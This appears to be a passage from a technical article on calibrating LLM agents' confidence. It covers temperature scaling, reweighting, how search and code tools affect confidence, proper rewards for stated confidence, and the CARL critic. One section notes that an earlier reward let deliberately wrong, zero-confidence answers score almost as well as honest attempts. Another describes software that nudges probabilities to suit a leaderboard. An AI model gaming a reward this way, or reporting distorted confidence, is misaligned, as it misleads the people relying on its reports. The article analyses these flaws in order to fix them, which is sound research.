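The three types of question are multiple choice, yes or no, and picking a level on a scale. Geuter and colleagues fit each temperature on kinds of task absent from the model's training data. This makes the fit more relevant to unfamiliar tasks, where a model is likely to be more overconfident than on tasks it was trained on.

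They also never let a temperature go below 1, so calibration can lower confidence but not raise it. They had found that Gemma models were especially overconfident. The floor keeps calibration from making such a model more confident when the data happens to make it look underconfident, as Alpaca did for Llama and Vicuna. With this floor, the Alpaca temperatures in the first table would have left those two models uncorrected and kept the improvements for OLMo-2 and Mistral, and average ECE would have been 0.143 instead of 0.170.

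However, the floor leaves real underconfidence uncorrected. Every temperature fitted on BALAR's mysteries was below 1, so a floor would have blocked all of those improvements. Suppose an agent gives a tool call 70% confidence when such calls succeed 86% of the time. Under the earlier 80% threshold, based on a gain of 1 for a success and a loss of 4 for a failure, the agent skips the call and misses an expected gain of 0.3. If it instead gave 90% confidence to a call that succeeds 64% of the time, it would execute the call and lose 0.8 on average. When mistakes do serious harm, it can be reasonable to miss some gains to guard against such losses.

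Using a separate temperature for each question type helps only if miscalibration depends on the type. BALAR's clinical cases and mysteries both ask for one option from a list, so they would share a temperature despite needing opposite corrections. Questions of the same type can also need different corrections when they involve different tools.

Another step in the software counteracts the floor. If the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8, the software moves it to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A 55% chance becomes 80.1%, just above the 80% threshold in the previous example. An agent acting on that number would execute the call and lose 1.25 on average. The software may do this because JevBench, the public leaderboard for these models, treats a middle band of yes/no probabilities as abstentions. A developer who needs the probabilities for decisions should take them before this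 step.

The temperatures also affect how much computation the model uses. In the latest version, a model can write some brief reasoning and answer again if its calibrated confidence is below a threshold. A higher temperature makes the model take this slower step on more questions. The second answer has its own temperatures, because reasoning can change how well confidence matches accuracy.

### Weighting the data before fitting

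Reweighting can help when the calibration data contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions. The weights apply to the examples used to fit T, and the model itself does not change. If a kind of task makes up a share q of the target tasks and a share p of the calibration data, each of its examples gets a weight of

w = q / p

The fitted temperature is the one that minimises the average of w times the log loss.

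The weights make the mix of tasks in the calibration data match the mix in the target data. If a kind of task makes up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the target data, its examples get a weight of 5, and their share of the total weight becomes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Successes and failures on the same kind of task get the same weight, so the weighted loss for that kind is still lowest at its true success rate, without the log-odds shift that class weights cause.

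If a sample has 50 clinical cases and 50 mysteries, with the confidences in the earlier example, and 90% of future cases will be mysteries, the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for clinical cases and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for mysteries. Weighting lowers the fitted temperature from 2.1 to 0.71. On the future mix, the average error would be 17 points with no correction, 24 with the unweighted temperature and 11 with the weighted one.

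Weighting does not remove the conflict between the two tasks. At T = 0.71, confidence on mysteries rises from 70% to 77%, closer to the true 86%, but confidence on clinical cases rises from 90% to 96%, further from the true 64%. If the agent can tell which kind of case it has, separate temperatures would correct both. A weighted temperature is more useful when the kinds are hard to tell apart or when some have too few examples to fit their own temperature.

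Large weights also make the fit less reliable, because a few examples dominate it. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 100 cases above, this gives about 61. With 90 clinical cases, 10 mysteries and an even mix as the target, it would give 36.

### The long-tailed method

Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, applied weighting to image classifiers trained on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images and many classes have only a few. Their calibration data had the same imbalance, but the classifiers had to work on a test set with equal numbers from each class. In general terms, their weight for an image x is

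w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p and q are how likely the image is under the calibration data and the target data. The average of w times the loss under p equals the average loss under q, because p cancels.

Nobody has target images from which to estimate q. Chen and Su give every image from a common class a weight of 1. For a rare class, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the classifier's internal features and shift it slightly towards the distributions of similar common classes. For example, the distribution for the rare class "woman" is shifted mostly towards those for "girl" and "boy". The weight of a rare-class image is its density under the shifted distribution divided by its density under the original one. They keep the weights between 0.3 and 5.0 so that no image counts for too much or too little.

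The table shows some of their results as ECE in percent. The ratio is between the sizes of the largest and smallest classes, and SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Training data, ratio | Test data | Uncorrected | Ordinary T | Weighted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100:1 | CIFAR-10 | 21.79 | 12.24 | 9.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 50:1 | CIFAR-10 | 17.36 | 7.65 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 10:1 | CIFAR-10 | 8.39 | 2.23 | 1.00 |
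| CIFAR-100, 10:1 (ResNet-32) | CIFAR-100 | 20.38 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | ImageNet | 10.18 | 6.72 | 3.45 |
| Handwritten digits, 50:1 | SVHN | 2.32 | 3.95 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, 10:1 | SVHN | 5.75 | 6.76 | 7.43 |

The weighted temperature had a lower ECE than the ordinary one in 25 of the paper's 28 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are the SVHN rows, where both temperatures made calibration worse, the weighted one more so.

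The improvement may not come from matching the target mix. If the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest and the target is balanced, an image from the smallest class should count about 100 times as much as one from the largest. Chen and Su leave out this ratio and compare only the densities within each class. In theory, those weights average 1 within each class before the limits apply, so the rare classes keep roughly their small share of the total weight.

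The weights emphasise unusual images within the rare classes, which the classifier is more likely to get wrong, and this raises T. The classifiers needed a higher T because they were more overconfident on the balanced test data than on the calibration data. The setting α controls how much each rare class borrows, and more borrowing generally gave a higher T. In the main experiments α was 0.998. With CIFAR-10 at 100 to 1, lowering it to 0.995 reduced ECE from 9.84% to 6.97%. At 10 to 1, values below 0.997 made the classifier underconfident. The best α therefore depends on the data, and finding it takes labelled target examples, which would also be enough to fit T directly.

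### What a developer must know about the target

Weighting requires some information about the new tasks. In the simplest case, the developer knows the mix of tasks, for example from a log in which 90% of requests are of one kind. If only unlabelled examples of the new tasks are available, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish them from the calibration examples. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, each calibration example gets a weight of r / (1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the example is from the new tasks. Chen and Su had no target examples to train a classifier on, so they had to assume that the target was balanced.

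The calibration data must also include every kind of task in the target. Weighting can't make up for a missing kind, because p would be 0. It could do little for the Llama model corrected with Alpaca if general instructions contain almost nothing that resembles a medical exam question. Weighting was similarly limited on artificially corrupted photographs, where the weighted temperature lowered ECE only from 58% to 40% for the classifier trained at 100 to 1.

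Finally, the chance of each outcome for a given input must stay the same. This is a reasonable assumption for clear photographs, because the correct label for a picture of a cat doesn't depend on how many cats are in the dataset. It is less safe for tool calls, because a search service may become less reliable while the requests sent to it look the same. Weights based on the requests would not change, and neither would T. The developer would need recent calls with known outcomes to detect the drop in reliability.

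## Search tools and code tools: training the agent's own confidence

An agent's tools can affect how confident it sounds as well as how often it is right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that web search made a model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less confident in them. They then trained agents to state their confidence more accurately, instead of correcting it afterwards.

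### Confidence on wrong answers

The pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with a tool explained in the prompt, and after further training in using the tool. The model had to end each response with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The search questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. With the code interpreter, the model wrote Python programs to solve mathematics problems from MATH-500 and from AIME, an American school competition.

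Xuan and colleagues averaged the model's confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. Each cell gives test accuracy followed by this average confidence, both in percent.

| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 15.5 / 87.9 | 34.3 / 90.1 | 43.1 / 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7 / 85.9 | 22.4 / 91.1 | 27.4 / 96.7 |
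| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2 / 96.8 | 4.4 / 91.5 | 18.2 / 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7 / 96.8 | 5.8 / 90.4 | 19.8 / 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4 / 97.1 | 48.6 / 91.3 | 77.0 / 89.0 |

With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, prompting alone moved confidence in the same directions, but by less. On Natural Questions it rose from 90.8% to 91.4%, and on MATH-500 it fell from 96.2% to 94.4%.

Confidence on wrong answers is only part of calibration, and the overall results are mixed. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent's accuracy rose by 28 points and its confidence on wrong answers by only 7, so its overall calibration probably improved. On HotpotQA, confidence rose by 11 points and accuracy by 9, so search probably made calibration slightly worse. Prompting the model to use code on MATH-500 lowered accuracy by 15 points but confidence by only 6.

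The code agent wasn't well calibrated either. Its ECE was 0.69 on both AIME tests, about the same as the search agent's 0.70 on HotpotQA, but only 0.15 on the easier MATH-500. Difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the tool. The study tested each tool on a different subject, so it can't show whether search would also inflate confidence on mathematics.

### Why the tools may differ

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A search engine nearly always returns results, whether or not they answer the question, while a code interpreter reports an error when a program fails.

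Suppose half of an agent's answers are right. If search results arrive in every case, their arrival is no evidence that an answer is right, and confidence should stay at 50% until the agent has judged what they contain. Now suppose that programs behind right answers never crash and 40% of those behind wrong answers do. A crash then means the answer is wrong, while a clean run raises the chance that it is right from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%. A clean run is weak evidence because a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing.

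One question was when Bombay became Mumbai. Without search, the model answered May 1996 with 80% confidence. The search engine then returned one passage dating the change to November 1995, which was the reference answer, and another dating it to March 1996. This disagreement should have lowered the model's confidence, but the prompted agent chose March 1996 with 95% confidence, and the trained agent chose it with 100%.

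Without code, the model gave a wrong answer to an AIME problem with 100% confidence. When it used code, its program failed with a syntax error, and it gave another wrong answer with 85% confidence. The error message may have lowered its confidence, but 85% was still far too high. It is plausible that such feedback reduces overconfidence, but the evidence is examples like this one, not an experiment that varied the feedback.

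### One temperature for two tools

Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to all its answers, but only 60% of its search answers and 80% of its code answers are right. All the answers have the same logit, so a shared temperature gives them the same corrected confidence, which must be wrong for at least one tool. Search needs a temperature of 5.4 and code needs 1.6. Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of search and code answers gives 2.6, which lowers every confidence to 70%.

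If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 67%. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it acts on all of them and loses an average of 0.2 points on each search answer, because only 60% of those are right. With a separate temperature for each tool, it would act only on the code answers.

To fit a separate temperature for each tool, the developer needs labelled outcomes for each one, a record of which tool produced each answer, and a rule for traces that use both, such as a search for a company's accounts followed by a calculation. A tool can also change while keeping its name. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, the trained 3B search agent was right 35% of the time with an old copy of Wikipedia and 76% of the time with a commercial search service. Its ECE was 0.610 with Wikipedia and 0.213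 with the commercial service, which implies an average confidence above 95% with both. A temperature fitted for one search engine would be badly wrong for the other, as with temperatures moved between benchmarks.

Temperature scaling is also harder to apply to stated confidences. When a model writes "95", the logits at that position show how likely it is to write "95", not how likely its answer is to be right. Dividing them by a temperature changes which number the model tends to write. A developer can compute a logit from the stated number instead, but, as described earlier, this fails for a stated 100%.

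### A reward for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can change the numbers that the model writes. The model makes several attempts at each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Search-R1, the method behind the trained search agent above, rewards only correct answers in the required format. Xuan and colleagues also reward the stated confidence q, written as a number from 0 to 1:

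reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁ (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ q²

Both constants are normally 0.5, and a response that breaks the format receives a penalty. Without that penalty, the reward for a right answer is 1.495 at 90% confidence and 1 at 0%. For a wrong answer, it is −0.405 at 90% confidence and 0 at 0%.

If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when

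q = β₁ p / (β₁ p + β₂ (1 − p))

With equal constants, this gives q = p, so the reward is proper. Unequal constants multiply the odds by β₁ / β₂, the same shift as a class weight. Setting β₂ to twice β₁ would turn a confidence of 50% into 33%. On SimpleQA-verified, this setting lowered the 3B agent's ECE from 0.192 to 0.158, as expected for an overconfident agent. But on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, doubling β₁ instead gave the lowest ECE, so the formula doesn't reliably predict the results.

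An earlier reward, 1 − (1 − q)² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, is also proper with respect to q, but it gives the model little reason to attempt hard questions. An honest attempt with a chance p of success earns p² on average, which is 0.01 when p is 10%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, almost as much. Under the new reward, the honest attempt earns p + 0.5p², or 0.105. With the earlier reward, the 3B agent reached a low ECE of 0.091 on Natural Questions, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

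### What the training changed

The table compares ordinary Search-R1 training to training with the new reward. The fourth column shows results for the Search-R1 agent after applying a temperature of 1.5. In the other columns with two values, the first is for Search-R1 and the second for the new reward.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE, Search-R1 | ECE, T = 1.5 | ECE, new reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
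| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1, 45.5 | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.600, 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 27.4, 29.2 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.286 | 0.599, 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA-verified | 34.8, 36.6 | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.192 | 0.702, 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1, 69.3 | 0.363 | 0.311 | 0.238 | 0.563, 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 54.8, 56.8 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.326 | 0.551, 0.641 |
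| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA-verified | 40.7, 40.9 | 0.441 | 0.385 | 0.150 | 0.776, 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7, 45.5 | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.272 | 0.634, 0.724 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 46.6, 45.9 | 0.408 | 0.343 | 0.269 | 0.671, 0.740 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA-verified | 42.2, 41.8 | 0.287 | 0.254 | 0.106 | 0.874, 0.929 |

The new reward improved both ECE and AUROC in every row, with little or no loss of accuracy. The gain in AUROC is more impressive because rescaling the stated confidences could not have produced it.

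The comparison with temperature scaling is unfair, however, because Xuan and colleagues set T to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data. They also don't explain how they applied it to stated numbers. Replacing every confidence with 50% would give a lower ECE than the new reward in all nine rows. A constant 50% also has a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the newly trained agents' scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA (0.255 to 0.348). The trained agents beat it only on SimpleQA-verified, with Brier scores of 0.106 to 0.191. A fitted temperature might well have produced a lower ECE than the new reward on many of these tests, if it could change the confidence of answers stated at 100%.

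The Brier scores also suggest that the smaller agents stopped giving graded confidences. On SimpleQA-verified, the 3B agent had an ECE of 0.192 and a Brier score of 0.191, and the 4B agent scored 0.106 on both. The two measures are equal when every confidence is either 0% or 100%, because squaring an error of 0 or 1 doesn't change it. On the Mumbai question, the newly trained agent still answered March 1996, but with 0% confidence.

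A proper reward shouldn't have this effect. It may occur because the training algorithm divides differences in reward by their spread among attempts at the same question. When every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because the stated confidences differ. The division magnifies those differences in reward and pushes the model towards 100% confidence, or towards 0% when every attempt is wrong.

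Temperature scaling can't correct an agent that reports only 0% or 100% confidence, but a developer can replace each value with its observed success rate. If the 3B agent reported only these two values on SimpleQA-verified, its published scores imply that about 83% of its answers at 100% confidence were right, and about 20% of those at 0%. Replacing 100% with 83% and 0% with 20% would then calibrate the agent on that test without further training.

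### Transfer to other tools and questions

With the commercial search service, the new reward lowered ECE for all three models, most of all for Qwen3-4B, from 0.140 to 0.034. But ranking, measured by AUROC, improved only for the 3B model, from 0.659 to 0.823. AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.790 for the 7B model and from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B.

Some of the other transfer results look better than they are. On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information by following links, the 3B agent's ECE fell from 0.868 to 0.033. But the agent answered only 3.0% of the questions correctly, so stating 0% confidence every time would have given an ECE of 0.030. Its AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The agent had apparently learned to give low confidence to every answer, which was reasonable given its accuracy on this test.

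For the code interpreter, Xuan and colleagues trained a separate 3B agent with the same reward. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 with almost no change in accuracy. On AIME 2024 it fell from 0.692 to 0.573, which still left the agent far too confident.

### A critic that predicts success

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) uses a probability of success to decide which parts of an attempt to reward, rather than asking the model for a confidence. Its method, CARL, adds a critic to the language model, a small network that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The critic makes a new prediction after each tool result and after each summary the model writes of a result.

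The credit for a step is the change in predicted success. For the last step, it is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the last prediction. An invented attempt shows how this works:

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction or outcome after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds a useful passage | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| The summary omits the key fact | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| The final answer is wrong | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

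A single reward for the whole attempt would penalise a good search along with a bad summary. Under CARL, an unnecessary search on an easy question receives little reward because the prediction was already high.

These credits depend on the scale of the predictions. Before training the 7B agent, Kumar and colleagues trained the critic alone on past attempts, half with tools and half without. The attempts included questions that the model could answer from memory and questions that it couldn't. This warm-up gave an ECE of 0.043, compared with 0.137 for a warm-up on randomly chosen attempts and 0.238 for no separate warm-up. The critic trained on random attempts compressed its predictions towards the average, so a true difference of 0.30 would appear as about 0.12. Because the outcome still counted as 0 or 1, this compression shifted credit away from the searches and towards the final answer.

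Accuracy on HotpotQA was 47.9% after the full warm-up, 43.8% after the random one and 39.2% from a cold start. The critic also became better at separating questions the model could answer without tools from those it couldn't, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.72 and 0.54 in the same order, so better calibration isn't the only possible cause of the higher accuracy. Platt scaling might have corrected the compressed scale of the random-data critic, but it could have done little for the cold-start critic, whose predictions carried almost no information.

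On questions that the 7B model could answer from memory, the CARL agent used tools 38.6% of the time and was 87.0% accurate, while a Search-R1 agent with the same critic warm-up used tools 82.6% of the time and was 77.2% accurate. On the other questions, CARL still used tools 97.8% of the time. The two systems differ in other ways, such as CARL's summaries, but a test on the 3B model supports the credit method itself. When Kumar and colleagues kept the steps but based each one's credit on the final outcome, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 40.9%.

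The critic is used only during training, unlike a probe that gates tool calls. The trained agent knows when to search, but it doesn't output a probability that a developer could compare with a threshold. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the critic could also be used at inference time to route questions to tools or larger models.

### What the training costs

The table compares the needs of all four methods. An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100 processor.

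| Method | Data | Access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few hundred labelled outcomes | Logits or probabilities | Less than a second |
| Class weight in a success predictor | The predictor's own training examples | The predictor's inputs | Almost none beyond ordinary training |
| Reward for stated confidence | Many questions with known answers | The model's weights | Reinforcement learning on the whole model |
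| CARL, 7B model | About 170,000 questions with known answers | The model's weights | About 820 H100-hours |

CARL's warm-up took about 420 of the 820 hours. It required 96,000 generated attempts, from which Kumar and colleagues built a training set of 32,000. Xuan and colleagues don't report total hours, but even their shortened run on a 14B model, with 100 training steps, comes to about 256,000 attempts.

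A developer who rents a closed model can't use either training method. One who controls the weights may find training worthwhile when the agent ranks its answers badly or has not learned when to search. But training also ties the agent's habits to the tools used in training. Giving the trained CARL agent a commercial search service raised its accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions needing two to four facts, from 30.4% to 45.0%. The agent had learned when to search while using a weaker engine, and adjusting that habit would take more training, whereas refitting a temperature would take only new labelled answers.
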